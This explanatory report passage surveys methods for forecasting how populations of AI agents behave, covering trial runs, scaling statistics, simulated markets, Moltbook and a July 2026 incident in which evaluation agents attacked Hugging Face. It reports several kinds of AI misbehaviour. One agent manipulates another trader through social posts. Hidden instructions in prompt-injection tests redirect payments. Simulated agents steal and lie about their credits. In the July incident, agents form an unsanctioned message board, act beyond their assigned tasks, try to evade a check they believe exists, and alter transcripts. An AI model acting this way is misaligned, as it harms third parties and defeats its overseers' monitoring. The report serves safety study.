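It is less clear how strongly language-model traders copy one another. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that similar prompts led to correlated trading in Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Both can be true, since copies of a model may act alike without paying attention to one another. To apply Kirman's model, an analyst would have to estimate a and b from the agents' measured response function.

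### Mixed markets and missing records

Because models differ, an average trader is a poor guide to how a market will behave. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 language models in asset markets and found that markets with several models could vary widely without any outside shock. A single average agent did not easily reproduce this variation, and agents that maximised their own profit could make prices more volatile. Markets with human traders are not a reliable guide either. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' strategies varied less than people's and did not reliably produce the large bubbles that such experiments are known for.

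A single agent can have a large effect here too. In an experiment cited in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social feed. The program learned to use the posts to manipulate another trader that followed market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

Nobody has yet studied live language-model traders the way Kirilenko and colleagues studied the E-mini. *Agentic Trading* (May 2026) found no studies of the market impact of large numbers of such agents. The simulations of hundreds of agents that followed in September begin to fill this gap, but they depend on assumptions about market depth and how other traders respond. The November survey found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Account-level measures of herding already exist, but none of the studies the survey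 reviewed had applied them to live trading by agents.

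## Trial runs of whole populations

The most direct way to predict what a population of agents will do is to run it in a test environment. The operator uses the real models, prompts and tools, repeats the run many times at several population sizes, and extrapolates the results to the size planned for deployment. This method doesn't require an equation for how agents respond to one another. But finding rare outcomes takes many runs, and the test environment has to resemble the real one.

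### How many runs to make

Suppose a harmful outcome has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that R runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴿ

If an outcome has probability p = 1% in each run, there is about a one in twenty chance that it will not appear in R = 300 runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). An operator who sees no failure in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. For more than about 30 runs, this upper limit is close to 3/R.

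| Runs, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing two designs also takes many runs. If one fails in 10% of runs and the other in 5%, the operator needs about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeating the same task is a poor way to look for rare failures. Suppose a population always fails on one task in 100 and never on the others. An operator who tries ten tasks 30 times each has a 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, probability of missing the failure. If the same 300 runs cover 300 different tasks, the probability is 5%. Repeating a task is still useful for measuring how much chance affects the outcome, and that effect was large in the opinion groups described earlier.

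### Why one size is not enough

A failure that is rare in a small population can be common in a large one. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance in each run of starting a harmful action that the others then copy. The action occurs in 0.1% of runs with 10 agents and 9.5% of runs with 1,000. An operator who makes 300 runs with 10 agents has a 74% chance of never seeing it, compared with 5% for 30 runs with 1,000 agents.

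If the planned population is too expensive to test, the operator can measure how the result changes with size and extend the pattern. Physicists call this finite-size scaling. For many averages, the simplest pattern is

Y(N) = Y∞ + a/N

where Y(N) is the average result with N agents, Y∞ is the result for a very large population, and a is a constant. Two sizes are enough to estimate Y∞ and a, and a third is needed to check the pattern.

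In the earlier example of agents copying a workaround, whether extrapolation succeeds depends on the population sizes used. The exact active share was 0.443 with 20 agents and 0.477 with 50, and extrapolating from these gives the correct value, Y∞ = 0.50. The share with 10 agents was 0.447, and extrapolating from 10 and 20 gives 0.44, because with only 10 agents the action dies out so often that the 1/N pattern does not yet hold. Extrapolation also magnifies random error. With 100 independent runs at each of the two larger sizes, the estimate of Y∞ would have a standard error of about 0.02, almost as large as the remaining difference between 50 agents and an infinite population.

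Different patterns can look similar at small sizes. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the effective number of independent agents with a two-parameter law:

N_eff = N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

If β = 0, this is the earlier formula with correlation c, and N_eff never exceeds 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c. For example, a population with β = 0 and c = 0.2 and one with β = 0.5 and c = 0.447 both have an effective number of 2.8 with 5 agents. With 10 agents, the values are 3.6 and 4.4, which would be hard to tell apart in a short trial. With 1,000 agents, they are 5 and 66.

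Finite-size scaling can also locate a tipping point. Suppose stubborn agents take over in half the runs when they make up 14% of 100 agents, 12% of 200 or 11% of 400. The excess over 10% halves each time the population doubles, so the tipping point for a very large population should be 10%.

Extrapolating from smaller trials fails if a new mechanism starts above the largest size tested. Suppose a shared service fails once more than 150 agents use it. Trials with 25, 50 and 100 agents would show no failures, and a smooth curve fitted to those results would predict none at 200. The size sweep in the naming game showed a similar problem, since the critical size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. For shared services, the operator can at least test the full load cheaply by replacing most of the agents with simple programs that send the same number of requests.

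### A peak at 16 agents

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, found a case where small trials would have pointed in the wrong direction. In their study, from NTT Research and Harvard, groups of 4 to 128 agents had to identify which of 28 countries a hidden flag belonged to. Each agent saw only a small piece of the flag. In the experiment on group size, all the agents ran on GPT-4o and talked in pairs, with one agent naming a country and giving a one-sentence reason. The researchers did about 40 runs at each size.

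Average accuracy, the share of agents naming the right country at the end, rose as the population grew from 4 to 16 agents, then fell in larger populations. The table shows how the runs ended. Its ranges cover different definitions of a split and of consensus, which required between 75% and 100% of the agents to agree. Runs that ended in neither consensus nor a split had more scattered opinions.

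| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The type of failure clearly changed with group size, as small groups often agreed on the wrong country and large ones often split. The exact position of the peak is less certain. With 40 runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and correct consensus was as common with 4 agents as with 16. No run with 128 agents ended in wrong consensus, but that rules out only rates above about 7%.

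Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change with the same formula that gives the number of runs needed. If a random piece of the flag clearly indicates a given country with probability a, a group of N agents has no such piece with probability (1 − a)ᴺ. In their model, about 29% of pieces clearly indicate the true country and 16% a rival. A quarter of groups of 4 have no clear evidence for the true country, and half have none for the rival. With 16 agents, these figures fall to 0.4% and 6%. Larger groups therefore nearly always contain agents convinced of each answer, who keep the disagreement going. The researchers chose some of the model's values to match the experiment, and the model puts peak accuracy at 32 agents instead of the observed 16, so it is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting the best group size.

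Small trials can also exaggerate how well a remedy works. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one eighth of the agents a more informative piece of the flag, accuracy rose by 40 points in groups of 8 but only about 17 in groups of 128.

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's summary of the work, Shaw describes the peak of 16 agents as specific to the task, model and communication design. Deployers therefore can't assume that the same number will suit their own systems, and Shaw recommends testing before adding agents beyond the peak.

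### Predicting the best team design

If trials of many teams follow a pattern, an operator might be able to predict how a new team will perform without running it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this idea at Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program combines;
- a centralized team, in which a coordinator assigns and checks the work;
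- a decentralized team, whose members debate; and
- a hybrid, with both a coordinator and direct contact between members.

They ran these designs with nine models on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in total, and tested each combination on 20 to 100 tasks. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a centralized team raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent agents reduced it from 57% to 17%.

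The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools, a single agent's success and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. It explained only 37% of the variation in success among combinations left out of the fit, but it correctly identified the best of the five designs for 87% of those combinations, compared with 20% for random choice. The designs' ranking was therefore easier to predict than their success rates, at least for familiar models and tasks.

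The equation did worse on three newer models tested on web research. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%.

| Model | Actual success, hybrid | Actual best design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | Centralized and decentralized, 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 44% | Decentralized, 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 40% | Centralized, 48% |

The average error across all five designs was 8 points, which was often larger than the differences between designs. The new models were also more capable than any used in the fit, so the predictions were extrapolations. A deployer could use such an equation to choose which designs to try, but should run the leading ones again after changing the model. The study's best-supported rule is that adding agents brings little benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks.

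Kim and colleagues also extrapolated the cost of larger teams. They fitted the number of reasoning turns, T, to the team size n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives 157 turns for 10 agents, with a stated 95% range of 143 to 172. That range is too narrow for any particular design, because the fit used averages across designs. Even at three agents, the designs ranged from 11 turns for independent agents to 26 for a debating team. An operator should fit a separate curve for each design.

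The best team size also depends on what is measured. When the same researchers varied the team from one to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but total use rose with every added agent.

### Markets of buying and selling agents

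Agents that trade on behalf of different people have conflicting goals, so a trial has to include both sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Each customer wants certain items and amenities. The researchers scored a market by consumer welfare, the total value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid.

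The experiments, each run five times, used two market sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They varied the models, the search system and the number of results an agent received. Some models came close to the highest possible welfare when they were given the three best matches directly. With ordinary search, longer lists of results lowered welfare. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the list from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

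Agents rarely waited to compare offers, which may be part of the cause. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. A longer list can bring in more early offers from unsuitable businesses.

This experiment suggests limiting how many results each agent sees, so that the list does not grow with the market. Five runs are enough to detect a drop of 44% or 65% if runs vary little, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even a market collapse that happens in 45% of runs would not appear in any of the five about one time in twenty. Two market sizes also can't show whether a pattern continues beyond 400 agents.

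A smaller trial used real goods. NDTV reports that in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend in an office market run by Claude agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes four parallel runs, only one of which determined which goods changed hands. The agents did not consult their owners once trading began. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* adds that two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, while the other two mixed it with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

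According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Running the same market with different models revealed this difference. An operator who relied on user satisfaction would have missed it, because participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

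### The same town run by different models

Some outcomes take days to develop. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated town for 15 days with ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents could work, write, trade, vote on laws, steal and attack one another, although the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The study's five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in the models used.

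| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes; 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all agents dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes and little coordination |
| All four models | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

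Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times. They report that the general outcome was consistent across runs, but they give detailed results for only one. If they ran a world five times and it collapsed every time, that would show only that its true collapse rate is probably above 55%. They present the results as illustrations, not a ranking of models, and they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

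The mixed world is the most useful for prediction because it tests whether results from single-model trials can be combined. In the world with only Grok agents, 4.6% of actions broke the explicit rules. At that rate, the Grok agents' 2,277 actions in the mixed world would have included about 105 violations, but there were only 10. The researchers suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Because there were only three Grok agents in a single reported run, their roles or chance could also explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a deployer who plans to mix models has to test the mixture.

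The results also depend on what the operator counts as a failure. The Claude world had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, with 18. The mixed world had 7, the Grok world 4 and the Gemini world 3. The Grok count covers only four days, but the Gemini and Claude counts both cover 15.

### What a test world leaves out

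The main objection to these trials is that the agents risk little, serve few real users and rarely meet programs that another organisation controls. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study in Emergence World, points out that one party runs every agent and the engine that enforces the rules. In a real deal, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have no one they both trust to enforce the rules.

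The designers have partly addressed this. Emergence World uses live weather, news and internet access, and mixes models from rival companies. But the same team still wrote all the instructions, and live data makes runs harder to repeat. Akkil and colleagues note that experimenters can turn off the live data, which makes comparisons cleaner but loses some realism. Project Deal had real owners and goods, though the sums were small and one company supplied all the agents.

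Bansal and colleagues defend using artificial customers and businesses because this makes experiments repeatable and attacks safe to study. They tested attacks by putting fake awards and hidden instructions in business descriptions. Some of the hidden instructions redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business, but nearly all the attacks failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that, unlike real competitors, their agents did not learn from earlier transactions.

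Pavlova and Tanaka compare their game to the organisms that biologists study in place of people. Findings from the game do not transfer directly to deployed agents, but researchers can replay a run of the game with one piece of evidence changed. They cannot do that after a real incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved more than 70,000 messages.

These replies make a good case for using trials to find failures and compare designs. An operator can vary the outside agents' models, goals and honesty, and check whether the same design remains safest. The replies are less convincing for estimating how often a failure will occur in deployment, because that depends on how often its triggers arise there. A trial without failures is also weak evidence about tactics it didn't include.

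Agents may also behave differently because they are in a test. The agents in the July incident were in a security evaluation. Pavlova and Tanaka recount that a few of them wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a message board, and the agents launched the attack partly to evade this imaginary check. A trial of a large population therefore needs its own containment, including limits on network access and a way to stop all the agents at once.

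## Watching a population after deployment

A deployed population keeps producing data after its trials have ended. Its operator can look for signs that the agents' behaviour is about to change, and can correct forecasts as new data arrive. Both work best if conditions change gradually and the operator already knows what the agents can do. Two populations from 2026, Moltbook (a social platform for AI agents) and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, differed greatly in this respect.

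### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Suppose an operator records every hour how far the share of agents taking some action is from its usual level. By the next reading, a deviation x has shrunk to a fraction α of its size, and a new random disturbance with variance σ² has been added:

next x = αx + disturbance

The number α is also the correlation between successive readings, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. If conditions stay the same, so does the variance V of the readings. The old deviation contributes α²V to it and the disturbance contributes σ², so V = α²V + σ², which gives

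V = σ²/(1 − α²)

| α | Readings until a deviation halves | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3σ² |

Near some tipping points, the pull back towards the usual level weakens and α approaches 1, an effect known as critical slowing down. In the earlier stability analysis, this corresponds to the eigenvalue λ rising to zero. An operator can therefore watch for rising autocorrelation and variance without a model of the agents.

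The variance formula assumes that the disturbances stay the same size, which is not always true. In the earlier example of agents copying a workaround, the action dies out as the spreading rate falls from 2 to 1. By the time the rate reaches 1.1, the autocorrelation over one time unit has risen from 0.37 to 0.90. But in a large population the variance has less than doubled, because fewer active agents produce smaller disturbances.

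Small changes in α are hard to detect. An estimate of α from n readings has a standard error of about √[(1 − α²)/n]. The operator needs about 560 readings before the change and another 560 after it for a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 to be twice the standard error of the difference. With hourly readings, each set takes more than three weeks to collect.

### Evidence from ecology

Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that such statistics could warn of sudden shifts in nature, such as a clear lake turning murky. Dai and colleagues (2012) found that laboratory populations recovered more slowly as they approached collapse. The signs are much harder to use outside the laboratory. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found this for honey bees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*.

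They first checked that a warning was possible in theory. In standard models of a colony, the number of bees falls to zero as the death rate of foragers slowly rises, and the colony recovers from disturbances more slowly as it nears collapse. Signs of this slowing were statistically significant in simulated records of 10,000 days, more than 27 years, but detecting them took longer and more frequent records than beekeepers usually have.

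In real hives, Proverbio and colleagues found similar trends in the temperature data, but these did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better but still weak sign of collapse. An operator of AI agents should likewise check whether the average of what they measure is changing before relying on more complicated statistics.

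There may be even less warning of a tipping point in populations with many interacting parts. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. In the simulated communities of *Human Values Matter* (2026), the autocorrelation was 0.985 under one set of agent values and 0.958 under another. If the simple formula holds, deviations take about 46 steps to halve in the first case and 16 in the second. This suggests that the first community is closer to a tipping point, but it doesn't show when the community would reach it.

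### Shifts that come without warning

Looking back at past collapses can make the method seem better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. Even so, 266 of 1,000 runs collapsed by chance.

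Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the runs as a whole. A stable population collapses by chance only if many losses come in quick succession. The last readings before the collapse are therefore far from the usual level and similar to one another, which raises both statistics. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would have found signs that conditions had changed, even though they had not.

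Analysts can make the same mistake with AI agents if they look for warning signs only in the logs of populations that failed. Suppose a population tips in 1% of weeks, and a sign appears before 80% of those shifts but also in 10% of ordinary weeks. Only about 7% of the warnings then come before a shift. To find this out, analysts have to apply the same test to populations that did not fail.

Chance shifts are common in small populations. In the workaround example, the workaround disappears from a population of 20 after 68 time units on average, even though the rates at which agents copy and drop it never change. The operator can estimate the risk, roughly 14% in any ten time units, but the earlier readings do not show a gradual loss of stability. Sudden shocks, such as the large sale before the flash crash, can also come without warning. The method is better suited to gradual changes, such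 as a slowly growing share of committed agents.

### Updating a simulation with live data

Live data can also improve a simulation's forecasts. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Start many copies of the simulation with different parameter values.
2. When a new reading arrives, give each copy a weight according to how well it predicted that reading.
3. Replace copies that have low weights with duplicates of those that have high weights.
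4. Run the copies forward to the next reading and repeat.

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 agents used a new tool, and each non-user that looked at a user adopted it with an unknown probability c. If c can be anything from 0 to 1, the average number of users forecast after three rounds can be anywhere from 100 to 570. If the operator counts 172 users after the first round, the best estimate of c is 0.8, and the forecast for round three is about 449 users, with a standard error of about 40. If the count after the second round is 286, the forecast stays the same but its standard error falls to about 16.

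Each reading becomes less useful over time. For the simple process with autocorrelation α, the error variance of a forecast k readings ahead is 1 − α²ᵏ times the normal variance. With α = 0.9, the error variance is 19% of normal for the next reading, 65% for the fifth and 88% for the tenth. With α = 0.5, it is already 75% for the next reading. A new reading therefore improves forecasts further ahead in a population that changes slowly.

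Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, measured how quickly the content of Moltbook changes. At scheduled times over two months, a program sampled up to 750 posts and converted each into numbers that represent its meaning. Much of the similarity between successive samples was gone after several hours, and there was no strong weekly cycle. A new sample would probably improve forecasts of what the agents will discuss in the next few hours, but help only a little with later ones.

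Updating a simulation's parameters doesn't correct wrong rules. If agents begin to do something that no copy of the simulation allows, every copy will fit badly, and reweighting the copies won't help. The poor fit is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show what the agents will do next.

### What researchers measured on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026 and listed more than 2.6 million registered agents two weeks later, though far fewer were active in the early data. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both mapped who responded to whom.

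| | Price and colleagues | Li, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 8 February | 4 February |
| Posts collected | 20,040 | 122,438 |
| Agents in the network | 14,067 | 22,021 |
| What counts as a link | Comment on a post | Comment on a post or reply to a comment |
| Share of links that were mutual | 1.0% | 12.9% |

Both groups found a few highly connected agents and little two-way conversation. Their estimates of mutual contact differ by a factor of about 13, probably in part because only the second group counted replies to comments. The data were also incomplete. Price and colleagues covered four more days but collected about a sixth as many posts, and they could retrieve at most 100 comments on each.

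An analyst would have to settle these differences before using either network in a cascade calculation. Neither network shows what the agents read, and an agent can copy a post without commenting on it. In a third data set, reported in Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), 86% of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. Most of these contacts therefore seem to have come from a shared feed, so a well-mixed model may be a better starting point than a fixed network.

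Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Most accounts were active only briefly, and 46% posted or commented just once. The average account is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, as the average trader was in the flash crash.

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. They found many of the statistical patterns known from human communities, such as a very unequal distribution of activity and a predictable decline in attention to older posts. An operator might use these patterns to forecast the load on the platform, but not to predict which post will become popular.

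The agents also seem to have had little lasting influence on one another's topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than expected by chance. Agents also did not move towards the topics of their own most popular posts. The average content of the platform settled within days, although individual posts remained varied. If influence is this weak, an agent's own past posts may be enough to predict its usual topics. But this test would miss short-lived influence, such as many agents copying one action on the same day.

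### How far people steered the agents

All these forecasts are less useful if people were deciding what the agents posted. According to Ning Li, security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. Agents with the same owner may act together, so the effective number of independent agents could be much closer to the number of owners.

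Ning Li used timing to estimate how many agents acted by themselves. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account with at least five posts, the study divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average. It classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous (15% of accounts) and those with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people (55%). The other 30% were unclear.

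These shares are uncertain. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability one half each time has a ratio of about 0.71, so the method would class it as unclear even though no human is involved. The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, but the study is inconsistent about which accounts returned first. One passage reports that it was those with irregular timing, and another that it was those with regular timing.

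There is stronger evidence that a few operators could suddenly change the platform. Four accounts wrote almost a third of the comments in this data set, often within seconds of one another. Of their dated comments, 256 were posted before 5 February and 118,199 on that day. A forecast based on the earlier days would have missed this burst, because it probably resulted from a decision by someone outside the population.

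### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started experiments in a security evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one of them set up a message board that evening, using a system the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

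The agents also organized themselves. One coordinator gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents divided these into smaller tasks. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after one agent found a promising approach and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Activity fell on 12 July when many runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not determine.

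Before the board existed, a model of isolated agents would have predicted no cascade. A model of messages alone would have missed the attack, because agents discovered that action during the run. Moltbook's designers decided in advance how agents could meet and what they could do on the platform, whereas the agents in July created the contact network and many of the available actions themselves.

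### What each method would have needed to know

The table lists information that an analyst would have needed in advance to forecast each population.

| Method | Moltbook | July agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equation | How an agent responds to the posts in its feed | That the agents would find a way to meet, and how they would respond |
| Cascade calculation | Which posts each agent reads | A contact network that did not yet exist |
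| Fitted influence model | What each agent read before it posted | Records of similar agents in contact |
| Grouping | Which accounts share an owner | Which agents would coordinate and which would follow |
| Simulation or trial run | The real mix of models, instructions and owners | The shared systems, the faulty tasks and a large enough population |
| Early-warning statistics | A gradual change and a long enough record | A gradual change and a long enough record |

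A trial run might have revealed the most about the July agents, but it would have needed to be large, because a small one would probably have missed a discovery that each agent had only a tiny chance of making. It would also have needed similar tasks, because the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible.

According to an OpenAI presentation that METR cites, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI could have used this evidence to forecast that large groups would find ways to communicate, and perhaps to estimate how readily agents would join one another's projects. It would have been much harder to predict that they would attack Hugging Face in particular.

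Early-warning statistics would probably have helped little. The board was a little over two days old when the attack began, which gives about 60 hourly readings. Comparing the first half of these readings with the second could barely have shown a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.9. There is also no evidence that a stable pattern was slowly weakening, since the agents changed course after a discovery.

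A much simpler alarm could have given more notice. The operator expected no messages between isolated agents, so even one was a sign that its model was wrong. An alert at that point would have come more than two days before the attack. Once the board was running, the operator could also have measured how quickly agents joined shared projects and combined this with its launch schedule, since new groups of agents started on 10 and 11 July.

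Such monitoring depends on reliable records. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the changes it saw were small tests. Its investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and a small fraction of the activity was missing. Operators who want to forecast from live data therefore need to store logs where the agents can't change them and record any contact agents make outside the channels provided.
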